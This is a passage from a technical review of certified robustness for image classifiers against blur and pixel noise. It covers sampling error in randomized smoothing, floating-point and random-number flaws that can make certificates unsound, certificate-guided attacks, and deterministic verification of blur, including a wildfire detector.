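Smoothing covers the worst blur, but its α applies to each picture separately. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a system certifies every frame with α = 0.001, the expected number of unjustified certificates is at most 108 an hour. This limit holds even though neighbouring frames look alike, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related. Safety standards use failures per hour of operation, so the hourly total is more relevant than the figure for one frame.

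A certificate is unjustified when the sample overstated the vote share, so that the reported radius is larger than the theorem allows. A successful attack need not exist, and the excess is usually tiny. With a true vote share of 0.99, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, a sample four standard deviations too favourable gives a radius of 1.170 instead of the correct 1.163. Such a sample occurs about three times in 100,000 runs. An attack that stays within the reported radius can succeed only if the smoothed classifier's answer changes between the correct radius and the reported one. For most pictures it probably doesn't, since the ImageNet attack described earlier usually failed even at 1.5 times the certified radius.

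An attacker also can't easily tell which frames have an unjustified certificate. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' threat model, the system draws fresh noise for every picture, and the attacker chooses the disturbance without knowing that noise. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly is in a stronger position, because each attempt gets a new draw. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one unjustified certificate can be as high as 63%.

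### Confidence is cheap, but a large radius is expensive

The simplest reply to the figure of 108 is to demand more confidence. If the class has a true vote share p, the chance that all n copies vote for it is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous vote is the p at which this chance equals α, so p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ. Dividing α by the 108,000 frames in the hour, which gives about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per frame, keeps the chance of any unjustified certificate in that hour at or below 0.001. This lowers the largest radius only to 3.56σ. If the same 0.001 is divided over ten years of continuous recording, about 9.5 billion frames, the largest radius is still 3.43σ.

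The loss is equally small when the vote isn't unanimous. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the radius drops from about 2.29σ to 2.26σ when the frames of one hour share α. For the blur certificate with a mean strength of m = 10, the strongest blur that a unanimous vote can certify falls from s = 89 to s = 79, which reduces the kernel radius from 9.4 to 8.9 pixels. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

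Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra copies because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Restoring the full 3.81σ radius at the shared α, a failure probability 108,000 times smaller, takes about 268,000 copies per frame, or 2.7 times as many. The required number grows much faster with the radius. At α = 0.001, certifying 4σ requires a unanimous vote of about 218,000 copies, and 5σ requires 24 million.

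But even 100,000 copies per frame are unrealistic for video. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor, so an hour of video would take 3,300 processor-hours. A system that has to keep up with a camera would use far fewer copies, and with fewer copies extra confidence costs more:

| Unanimous copies | Largest radius, α = 0.001 per frame | Largest radius, 0.001 shared over 108,000 frames |
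|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.96σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.09σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.90σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.56σ |

### Better estimates and early stopping

The Clopper–Pearson bound usually errs with probability below α, because a vote count is a whole number and so the bound can take only certain values. Voráček observes that the bound never overstates the true vote share when that share is above α^(1/n). The radius is then smaller than necessary.

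His remedy adds a random number to the calculation, which fills in the steps between possible counts and makes the error rate exactly α. No other valid interval for a vote count is tighter. The improvement is greatest near unanimity, but even with 100,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, it is below 0.03σ in half of all runs. The exact bound also makes the hourly figure of 108 the expected number of overstated vote shares, rather than an upper limit on that number as it is with the ordinary bound.

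Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, estimates the top class's lead over the runner-up directly instead of bounding the two shares separately, as is usual. On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy from 77.4% to 78.0% at a radius of 0.5, and from 66.2% to 67.0% at 2.0. Liang also reports 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where the standard method certifies nothing. That result is less credible than the small gains at modest radii because it appears to conflict with the limit for unanimous votes. A classifier whose true share is α^(1/n) also produces a unanimous vote with probability α, so a valid bound can't rule it out.

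Early stopping saves much more computation. The operator often needs only a yes or no at one fixed radius, and a few copies may be enough to decide. But the operator can't check the result after every copy and stop when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled. If a test with a fixed sample size of 100,000 copies turns out to need slightly more, it has already used up its α, and adding copies would invalidate it.

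Voráček solves both problems with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every copy. The chance that any of these bounds is ever wrong is at most α. One of his constructions updates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. The update after 2ᵏ copies is allowed to fail with probability at most α/(k(k + 1)). Since ½ + ⅙ + 1/12 + … = 1, these limits add up to α.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the required radius is also 0.5. The vote share must then exceed Φ(1), or 84.1%. After 64 unanimous votes, the permitted failure probability is 0.001/42 and the lower bound is 84.7%, so the system can issue the certificate and stop. Pictures whose true share is close to 84.1% still need many copies. Voráček proves that his method needs the fewest copies possible, up to a constant factor.

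*RRISE* mentions another way to reduce computation: reusing information from certifying one classifier when certifying a related one. Such methods lower the average amount of computation, but they must still run the network on noisy copies of each new picture.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certification vote with a test on a single noisy copy, such as whether the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled pictures similar to those the system will receive. ProxC guarantees only that, on average, at most a share α of future pictures will both pass the test and have an answer that the attacker has changed.

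On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 and with α = 0.05, the quick test approved 56.1% of pictures with one run of the network, while smoothing certified 70.1% with 1,950 runs. Both need another 50 runs to choose the label. However, the quick test's guarantee can hold even if one particular stop sign fails every time, as long as such pictures are rare, so it gives little protection against an attacker who can choose which picture to disturb. If the attacker disturbs every frame of the hour, an α of 0.05 permits an average of 5,400 approved frames with a changed answer.

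### The ideal vote and the sampled vote

The smoothing theorem concerns an ideal vote over all possible noisy copies, but a deployed system must answer from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure returns an answer different from the ideal one with probability at most α. Suppose an operator certifies a clean picture and the system later receives a disturbed version within the certified radius. A wrong answer then requires an error in either the sample used for certification or the one used for prediction, so its probability is at most 2α. The theorem doesn't guarantee that PREDICT will return an answer.

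Near the edge of the certified radius, the guaranteed vote share approaches one half, and PREDICT abstains when the vote is that close. The lead it requires depends on the number of copies. The table gives the worst case allowed by the theorem at α = 0.001 for the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.989 and a radius of about 1.15, if all other votes go to one rival:

| Copies per answer | Share of the sample needed | Distance beyond which PREDICT may abstain more than half the time |
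|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 1.12 |

With 100 copies, roughly the last fifth of the radius protects against a wrong answer without ensuring a usable one.

### Abstention as an attacker's goal

Some attackers only need the classifier to abstain. If a car brakes or hands control to the driver whenever its sign recogniser abstains, an attacker who wants to stop the car doesn't need to make it misread the sign.

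Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. The formula for the guaranteed share shows how much this costs. To keep the share at or above some q greater than one half, the radius becomes

σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Requiring a guaranteed share of q = 0.6 reduces the radius in the example from 1.15 to 1.02. At a distance of 1.02, PREDICT with 1,000 copies abstains at most about once in a thousand attempts. The guaranteed share after a blur of strength s is 1 − e^(s/m)(1 − pA), so with m = 10 the same requirement reduces the blur certificate from s = 38.2 to s = 35.9.

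The loss is larger when a system certifies each picture on arrival and rejects any answer whose radius is below the expected attack size r. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate. An attacker who moves the picture by r can reduce its certified radius by up to r. Apart from sampling error, the system is guaranteed to accept the altered picture only if the clean picture had a radius of at least 2r.

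In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results with σ = 0.50, certified accuracy was 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Against attacks of size 0.5, such a system guarantees an accepted, correct answer for 37% of pictures. For another 9%, an attacker may be able to force a rejection. With σ = 0.25, the system can't guarantee acceptance for any picture, because that requires a certified radius of 1.0 and the system can certify at most 0.95 with 100,000 copies.

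## Can a certificate be wrong because of how it is computed?

The failure probability α accounts only for an unlucky sample. The smoothing theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and noise that follows the stated distribution, and the version for blur assumes that blur strengths add exactly. A computer meets these assumptions only approximately. If the approximation error affects the result, a certificate can be false on every run, however small α is.

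### How rounding makes noise recognisable

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The format that neural networks commonly use keeps about seven decimal digits. The numbers a computer can store are therefore closer together near zero than further away.

Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Between 0.1 and 1 it could store multiples of 0.001, but between 0.01 and 0.1 it could store multiples of 0.0001. To bring a pixel with value 0.824 down to about 0.012, the noise must be about −0.812. The computer can store such noise only as a multiple of 0.001, so the sum is a multiple of 0.001 too. A black pixel, with value 0, can become 0.0123 because the computer can store noise of 0.0123. A noisy value of 0.0123 therefore can't have come from 0.824.

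The guarantee requires the noisy copies of two neighbouring pictures to overlap largely. For a single pixel they still do, but across a whole picture the small differences add up. Voráček and Hein (2022) calculated the effect in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, and a neighbour that differs from it by at most two grey levels per value. For all but the darkest values, they could choose the neighbour so that at most 99% of the noisy results could also have come from it. If this holds for half of the values, the chance that a whole noisy copy could have come from the neighbour is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Probably none of 100,000 copies could have come from it, so without assumptions about the base classifier, the vote on one picture gives almost no information about the vote on the other.

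### False certificates built on purpose

Voráček and Hein built classifiers that exploit this. The simplest takes a single pixel as input and checks whether the noisy value could have come from 0.82. With σ = 0.5, it returns class 1 on practically every noisy copy of 0.82, but on only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 0.82, yet the smoothed classifier returns a different class at 0, which is within that radius.

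A larger version has a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 real images from the CIFAR-10 test set at an ℓ2 radius of 3, with α = 0.001, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Its detection part needs only layer types found in ordinary neural networks.

Voráček and Hein describe how a company could use this to cheat an inspector who certifies classifiers on a known set of test pictures. The company would add the false behaviour for those pictures and use an ordinary network for everything else. They compare this to carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

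The examples show that the standard procedure is unsound as implemented, but not that ordinary training produces such classifiers. A network trained to recognise animals has no obvious reason to react to the last digits of a pixel value. However, the theorem applies to any base classifier, which is its great advantage, so the procedure does not rule out one that does react to them.

### A repair that needs a fair coin

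The repair rounds each noisy pixel value to the nearest grey level, including extra levels below black and above white, before the base classifier receives it. The theorem applies to any base classifier, so the rounding can count as part of the classifier. After rounding, a noisy pixel has only a few thousand possible values. The program calculates the probability of each value to high precision and picks one directly using a 64-bit random number, so it doesn't rely on an inexact sum of pixel and noise.

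The method assumes only a source of independent random bits that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that limited precision gives even one pixel the wrong value is below four in a million. In the single-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, correctly below 0.82.

The added time depends on whether the program reuses its noise. If it draws one set of noise for all the test pictures, certification takes almost exactly as long as before. With fresh noise for every picture, the time rises from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 copies. Reuse leaves each certificate valid at the stated α, but failures can occur together rather than independently. Reuse is also riskier outside a fixed test set, because α applies only to pictures chosen without knowledge of the noise.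 An attacker who obtained the stored noise could search for pictures on which it produces a misleading vote.

The repair hardly changed the results on the trained networks that Voráček and Hein tested. For one CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. Across their CIFAR-10 tests, the difference was at most one percentage point, and sometimes the repaired version did better. The published accuracies for pixel noise are therefore probably close to what a sound procedure would give. For images, the repair changes certified accuracy so little that there is little reason to omit it where someone might cheat.

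### Rounding errors in deterministic verifiers

Methods without sampling also compute their certificates in floating-point arithmetic. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, where they could exist if the computed radius were slightly too large.

Jin and colleagues began with linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat boundary. The exact radius is the distance to that boundary, so no attack inside it should succeed. On randomly generated classifiers with enough inputs, about half of the attacks succeeded. An attack counted as inside the radius if ordinary software computed the size of its disturbance as no larger than the certified radius, but rounding can make that computed size slightly too small. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the size instead, the success rate fell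 to about 5%.

They then tested two deterministic verifiers on small MNIST networks, using only the more lenient count. The first, β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the network's output layer by layer. It wrongly certified 53 of the 2,078 pictures for which the researchers had found an adversarial example. The other translates the network into a system of equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. On an ordinarily trained network, it wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 pictures (15.8%).

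The problem is usually smaller than these percentages suggest. In one of the linear examples, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial example lay at a distance of 333.6087764918924. An error in the thirteenth decimal place matters very little to a defender. But Jin and colleagues also constructed a linear classifier with extreme numbers whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000, so no fixed safety margin is enough for every model.

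Interval arithmetic is a sound alternative. It replaces every number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit, always rounds the lower limit down and the upper one up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, none of the attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded. Jin and colleagues left applying it to neural network verifiers for later work. Voráček and Hein note that some verifiers already allow for rounding, and think the problem can be fixed for deterministic methods in general.

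Rounding therefore affects deterministic and smoothing certificates differently. A deterministic verifier follows the calculation through the network, so it can track how far each rounding error might spread. Smoothing uses only the base classifier's votes, and a tiny rounding error can change a vote if the classifier is sensitive to the last digits.

Jin and colleagues also report attacks on smoothed MNIST classifiers, with success rates of up to 21%. Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce this result and doubt that rounding explains it. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each picture and, as they read the paper, counted any change in the sampled majority as a success, without checking whether the majority's lead could be due to chance. The figures support this objection, because using more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error, and at the highest noise level the success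 rate fell from 21% with 100 copies per vote to 5% with 10,000.

### Weak and manipulated random numbers

The repaired procedure still needs truly random numbers, but most programs use a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value. A second routine then converts these numbers into ones that follow the bell curve that smoothing requires.

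In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied what happens if an attacker controls the source of randomness. They altered a widely used generator so that the noise was lopsided or had the wrong spread, then certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with a standard smoothed network. In the worst case, the certified radius was 81 times as large as with proper noise. In the same test, among the pictures that got the same answer with proper and altered noise, 28% received a radius more than 1.5 times too large. An attacker can also make the radii too small, which wastes computation or causes abstentions.

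The factor of 81 comes from a single picture whose correct radius was almost zero. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of 0.80, so the correct radius was at most about 0.01. The 28% is a better measure of the damage. It counts radii that the proof doesn't support, but Dahiya and colleagues didn't search for adversarial examples within those radii.

Standard checks may miss the manipulation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a suite of tests for random number generators, originally intended for cryptography. The most effective of these tests clearly detected the subtlest alterations only in sequences of more than 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100. Tests of whether the noise follows a bell curve caught most of the alterations, but none reliably caught them all.

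Cryptography needs a generator whose output is unpredictable, but a smoothing certificate also depends on the noise having the right distribution. Dahiya and colleagues therefore warn that a cryptographically secure generator isn't enough if someone can tamper with the step that turns its output into noise. Voráček and Hein's method makes that step exact, and they recommend a cryptographically secure generator as the best practical substitute for the coin flips the method assumes. Using the method with such a generator would remove the unintentional errors, but it wouldn't protect against someone who can replace the program.

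Dahiya and colleagues accept that they assume a powerful attacker, since anyone who can alter the random number generator may also be able to alter the classifier. But the random numbers may come from a supplier or a cloud service, and weakened generators have been distributed before. The US National Security Agency promoted one that a security company then adopted as its default. The researchers recommend opening a generator's design and code to inspection, and running several tests on about 100,000 values from the distribution that the application actually uses. Continuous testing is impractical because NIST's suite takes hours, so operators of critical systems should protect the integrity of the generator and the reshaping step.

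Deterministic certificates avoid this weakness because they use no random numbers. The experiments cover only pixel noise, but blur certificates depend on the random number source in the same way. In the earlier example, the base classifier fails on every copy blurred beyond strength 45.1. With a mean strength of m = 10, its correct certificate extends to s = 38. If the generator secretly drew blurs with a mean strength of 5, far fewer copies would be blurred beyond 45.1. The formula, still using m = 10, would typically certify s ≈ 75 from 100,000 copies, although the answer changes by s = 42 at the latest.

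### Blur on a pixel grid

The blur certificate also relies on the rule that blur strengths add, which is exact for continuous Gaussian kernels on an unbounded image. A program approximates this kind of blur by sampling the kernel at whole-pixel distances, cutting off its tails, and filling in values beyond the image's border, and it may also round the result to whole grey levels. A calculation on a single row of pixels shows how much each step matters.

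Sampling the curve introduces a noticeable error for very mild blurs. For s = 0.25, the weights are 0.787 in the centre and 0.106 on each side, with almost nothing beyond, so their variance is 0.215 instead of 0.25. Two such blurs should be equivalent to a single blur of strength 0.5, but on a dot of 200 grey levels in a black row, the two blurs leave a peak of 128 and the single blur leaves 113. By s = 1, the variance of the sampled kernel is correct to five decimal places.

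Cutting off the kernel's tails has little effect. If a program ignores everything beyond three standard deviations, a kernel with s = 9 reaches 9 pixels to each side, so applying it twice reaches 18 pixels, while a single kernel with s = 18 reaches only 13. The results can't be identical, but the peak of the same dot is 18.9 grey levels in one case and 18.8 in the other.

Borders can cause a larger error. Take the row 90, 10, 10, 10 and the kernel ¼, ½, ¼, and let the program repeat the end pixels beyond the border. Blurring twice gives

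60, 35, 15, 10

but blurring once with the combined kernel gives

65, 35, 15, 10.

The two routes agree if the program extends the row past the border with its mirror image, because the blurred row is then also mirrored at the border. Both give 60 for the first pixel.

Rounding to whole grey levels changes each value by at most half a level. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, these errors typically have a combined ℓ2 size of about 0.44. The smoothed classifier's random blur then averages out most of this error, leaving about 0.04 after a further blur of strength 10.

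These differences are small, but the theorem doesn't allow for them. In principle, one could build a base classifier that returns A only for exact blurs of one stored photograph. The vote on that photograph would be unanimous, giving a certificate up to s = 89. If someone then blurred the photograph and saved it with whole grey levels, the blurred copies made from that file would no longer be exact blurs of the original, and the classifier might not return A for any of them. The certificate would still be correct for ideal blurs, but it would guarantee nothing about the rounded files that people send in practice.

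An ordinary network probably reacts much less. Li and colleagues already used computer-made blurs in their attacks, and accuracy stayed above the certified figures. Neither they nor Hao and colleagues report how much the pixel grid changes a certificate. The surrogate that Hao and colleagues use also adds an error.

A stricter implementation seems feasible, because some families of kernels combine exactly on a pixel grid. In one family, the kernel weights are the probabilities of the possible differences between two independent Poisson counts, each with mean s/2. Each kernel has variance s and closely resembles a Gaussian unless s is small. Because Poisson means add, two such kernels combine into a third of the same family, so with mirrored borders the addition rule holds exactly, apart from floating-point error. Adding light pixel noise to each blurred copy could account for rounding to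 grey levels, but it would make the certificate smaller. A deterministic verifier that works directly with the program's own kernels wouldn't need the addition rule.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A correctly computed certificate can still help an attacker, because it shows where searching is pointless. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used certificates to guide an attack. While the classifier still gave the right answer, their search skipped the certified region and continued just outside it. Once they found an adversarial example, they computed its certificate too, which showed how far they could move the picture back towards the original without losing the wrong label. This made the disturbance smaller and harder to notice.

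On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5, the new attack's successful disturbances had a median ℓ2 size of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best of four established attacks, and it took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for the established one, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the pictures, compared with 82%. The medians include only successes, so they may partly reflect easier pictures. Among the pictures that could be attacked, the new attack found the smallest disturbance for 84%.

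None of this makes a certificate false, because the adversarial examples all lie outside the certified region. The weakness also affects certificates computed without sampling. Cullen and colleagues attacked a small MNIST network with deterministic certificates from interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values in each layer. Their attack, which used the certificates, again did better than a standard attack that didn't use them.

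*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had already shown that an attacker can obtain a large certified radius for a wrong label. The researchers made large but inconspicuous changes to a picture, such as smooth shifts in colour and brightness, that moved it far inside the region the classifier assigns to a wrong class. They stress that the certificate remains valid, but a system that treats a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy answer would accept the picture.

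Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping both certificates and vote shares confidential, because anyone who knows the shares and σ can calculate the radius. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Their attack needs certificates for many altered pictures as well as the original, and an attacker with a copy of the network can compute them all. Secrecy also prevents customers and inspectors from checking the certificates.

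The experiments again use only pixel disturbances. Secrecy would help even less against blur, because an attacker can try blur strengths across the whole range.

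## Can robustness to blur be proved without sampling?

A deterministic verifier is a program that traces a network's arithmetic to work out which answers are possible over a whole range of inputs. It draws no random copies, so it has no α. It can also certify an ordinary network without turning it into a smoothed classifier. But it has to analyze every layer, which gets harder as the network grows and as the disturbance gains more parameters. Blur has few parameters, so it suits this approach. Verifiers can already handle a simple model of camera shake on a network with millions of weights, but Gaussian blur and realistic lens models need a further approximation.

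### Carrying intervals through a network

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then replaces every negative sum with zero. The second step, called ReLU, causes most of the difficulty in proving robustness. Each neuron either keeps its sum or outputs zero, and thousands of neurons allow far too many combinations to check one by one.

Take a tiny network with one input z between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

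h₁ = max(0, 2z − 1)

h₂ = max(0, z)

Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 0.4 + h₂ − h₁. A certificate requires proving that this lead is positive for every z in the range.

Bound propagation replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it, and carries these intervals from layer to layer. Here 2z − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The resulting lower bound on the lead is 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6, so the proof fails, even though the true lead never falls below 0.4. The bound is too loose because it combines h₂ = 0 with h₁ = 1, which would require z to be 0 and 1 at once.

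Branch and bound deals with this by cutting the range into pieces and repeating the calculation on each.

| Range of z | h₁ | h₂ | Lowest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.15 |

The verifier succeeds on the lower half at once. It fails on the upper half but succeeds on each of that half's two halves, so three pieces cover the range and the certificate holds. This proof covers every value of z in the range, while testing three values would leave those between them unchecked. If the lead were negative for some z, the verifier could stop as soon as it found one and return it as a counterexample.

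Better verifiers use straight-line bounds instead of fixed numbers. On the full range, h₁ is never above z and h₂ equals z, so the lead is at least 0.4 + z − z = 0.4. This proves the claim without any splitting, because both bounds preserve how the neurons depend on z.

Splitting the input is practical only when the input has few numbers. If blur strength is the only number that varies, halving its range gives two pieces. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For noise that can change each pixel independently, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, treating positive and negative values of a neuron's input sum as separate cases, but the number of cases can still double with every neuron.

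### Writing camera shake as a layer

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, reduce a whole picture's blur to one input number. They start from the kernel that leaves a picture unchanged, which has weight 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere, and move in a straight line to the kernel for the full effect. For a motion blur three pixels long, on a single row of pixels, the kernel at strength z is

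z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3.

At z = 0 the picture is sharp, and at z = 1 each pixel becomes the plain average of itself and its two neighbours. The weights always add up to 1, so the overall brightness stays the same.

Apply this to a row that crosses an edge:

10, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100

The full blur gives 10, 10, 40, 70, 100, 100. At strength z the row is

10, 10, 10 + 30z, 100 − 30z, 100, 100.

Convolution is linear, so if the kernel is K = Az + B, with fixed grids A and B, blurring any picture gives the original convolved with A, multiplied by z, plus the original convolved with B. Every pixel of the blurred picture is therefore a fixed number plus a multiple of z, and two ordinary convolutions provide all the numbers the verifier needs.

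These numbers become the weights of an extra layer in front of the network. The layer takes z and outputs the blurred picture, exact apart from rounding, which the original network then classifies. The extended network has a single input, and a standard verifier can check whether its answer stays the same for every z from 0 to a chosen limit. Input splitting works as in the two-neuron example.

An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to cover all blurs of a given kernel size at once. It gives each pixel an interval from the darkest to the brightest value in its neighbourhood, then lets all pixels vary independently. In the row above, the third and fourth pixels could each take any value from 10 to 100. The third could then be 100 and the fourth 10, but no single averaging kernel produces both, because a kernel that gives the third pixel the value of its right-hand neighbour also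 gives the fourth the value of its own right-hand neighbour. A proof by this method covers many more kernels than one by Brückner and Lomuscio's method, but the verifier also has to rule out errors on a vast number of pictures that no blur produces.

### What the verifier could prove

Brückner and Lomuscio tested camera shake in four directions, box blur (a plain average over a square of pixels) and sharpening, with kernels 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide. Their largest network was a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They chose 50 test pictures that it labelled correctly and allowed 1,800 seconds for each proof. The table gives the number of these pictures for which the verifier proved that the label stays correct.

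| Disturbance | Width 9, strength up to 0.2 | Width 3, full strength | Width 5, full strength | Width 7, full strength | Width 9, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Box blur | 46 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Camera shake, 0° | 45 | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Camera shake, 45° | 46 | 40 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 90° | 46 | 42 | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 135° | 45 | 35 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

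The verifier never ran out of time, and for every picture it could not prove robust, it found a strength at which the network gives a wrong label. The low figures for wide kernels therefore reflect the network's weakness, not a limit of the proof method.

The published run times appear to be totals for all the pictures tested with one setting, because some are far longer than the time limit for a single proof. If so, the proofs for ResNet-18 took an average of between 75 and 300 seconds per picture on a server with a 28-core processor.

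The evaluation also included three fully connected MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons each. Checking all 45 cases for one setting took at most about a minute and a half. For these networks, the direction of the shake mattered a great deal. With the widest kernel at full strength, the verifier proved 36 of the 45 cases at 90°, 26 at 0°, 16 at 45° and 13 at 135°. An engineer could use such results to decide which blurred pictures to add to the training data.

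Direction had the same but weaker effect in two other sets of CIFAR-10 networks, one with three small convolutional networks and one with a residual network trained on adversarial examples. Across all the tests, Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel size and strength affected the outcome much more than network size did.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's method, reimplemented for comparison, proved nothing on any of these networks, even with kernels three pixels wide. In nearly every case the verifier quickly found a misclassified picture inside the intervals. Such a picture need not be a possible blur of the original, so these failures don't show that the networks are weak against real blurs.

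### The limits of the straight line

Increasing the strength z blends more of the full blur into the sharp picture without lengthening the streak. With a kernel nine pixels long, z = 0.5 gives the centre pixel a weight of 0.56 and each of the other eight a weight of 0.06. A real streak five pixels long gives each of its pixels a weight of 0.2. The blend at z = 0.5 is roughly what a camera records if it stays still for half of the exposure and moves during the rest.

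A certificate for the nine-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover streaks of three, five or seven pixels, or streaks in other directions. Proofs at four angles don't guarantee protection against shake at every angle, because the network might fail at 20°. The theorem allows several strengths at once, so a verifier could mix several streaks in one proof, but the experiments use only one.

Camera shake in the dark usually comes with sensor noise. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, object that existing verifiers check blur and independent pixel noise separately. Their tool, VeriDou, covers continuous ranges of kernels and can combine them with pixel noise. They proved between 156 and 185 cases with motion-blur kernels alone, depending on the angle, but only between 53 and 126 with noise added. They attribute the drop to adversarial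 examples that the blur-only test leaves out.

### Why Gaussian blur is harder

Brückner and Lomuscio's experiments don't include Gaussian blur, whose kernel doesn't change linearly with its strength s. On a single row of pixels, the centre weight is 0.399 at s = 1 and 0.133 at s = 9. Linear interpolation gives 0.266 at s = 5, but the true weight is 0.178. A verifier that used the interpolated kernels would therefore prove a result about images that differ from the actual blurred ones.

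A verifier could fade in a fixed Gaussian kernel in the same way as a streak, but the faded pictures wouldn't be milder Gaussian blurs. To cover all strengths, it would have to cut the range into short stretches and allow for the error in each. Between s = 4 and s = 6, the line gives 0.181 at s = 5, much closer to the true 0.178. For a full picture, the line over this stretch is off by at most about three grey levels in any pixel, and halving the stretch reduces the error to about a quarter. The proof would then have to allow each pixel a small independent error on top of the blur. This restores some of the per-pixel freedom that makes verification take so much computation, but much less than a certificate for noise usually has to cover.

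*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses a related strategy for camera movement. It starts from an exact formula for each pixel's value at each camera position. Limits on how fast that value can change then give straight lines that stay above and below the true value throughout a range of positions. The network has to give the right answer for everything between the lines. This method needs no surrogate network, and the paper applies it to a classifier that recognises runways. A similar treatment of Gaussian blur looks feasible, since the formula for its kernel is simpler.

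### A wildfire detector

Some blurs have no convenient formula. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with an airborne system for spotting wildfires. The work was a joint project of the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious spots in infrared pictures. A second receives two successive 25 × 25 pixel frames of each spot and gives a score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

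A distant fire in its early stages is smaller than one pixel, so the sensor's optics determine how its light spreads. Manufacturing tolerances make this spread differ slightly even between sensors of the same model. Refaeli and colleagues wanted to prove that the second network still detects the fire whatever the spread. Four numbers describe each case: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, the width of the blur, and the fire's brightness. The manufacturer supplied a simulation that turns these numbers into a 5 × 5 pixel patch.

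Existing verifiers can't process that simulation, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it. They connected this network to the detector through a fixed layer that adds the patch to a recorded background without a fire. They then used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, to try to prove that the score stays above the threshold for every combination of the four numbers within set limits. Each proof had a limit of four hours on one graphics processor.

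| Outcome | Backgrounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for every permitted blur, position and brightness | 548 (27%) | 8,014 seconds |
| Counterexample found | 212 (11%) | 44 seconds |
| No answer after four hours | 1,251 (62%) | not applicable |

These counts add up to 2,011 backgrounds, although the experiment's description gives 1,698. The paper's overall average of 2,188 seconds is too low because it includes every timeout as zero. If each timeout counts as four hours, the average is about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours.

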